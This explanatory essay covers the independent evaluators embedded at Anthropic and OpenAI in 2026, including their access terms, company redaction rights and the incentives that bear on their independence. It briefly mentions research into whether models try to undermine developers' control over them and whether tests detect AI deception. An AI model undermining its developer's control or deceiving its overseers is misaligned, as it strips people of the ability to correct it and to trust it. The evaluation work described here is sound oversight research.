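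In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to that of its employees. The company wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

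This exception turned out to be important three weeks later, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that they depended on the missing evidence.

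Readers can therefore learn what METR thinks but can't fully check its reasons. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently. Competitors might well have learned something from the evidence if it had been published. One solution would be to show all of it to a second evaluator under the same rules and publish whether the two evaluators agree.

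OpenAI started a more limited programme in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

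In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than that. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but welcomed it because the evaluators were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

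An evaluator who needs an AI company's permission to work has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A bank, by contrast, cannot send government examiners away because it dislikes their findings. AI evaluators would be in a similar position if a law guaranteed their access and someone other than the developer paid them the same amount whether their reports were reassuring or alarming.
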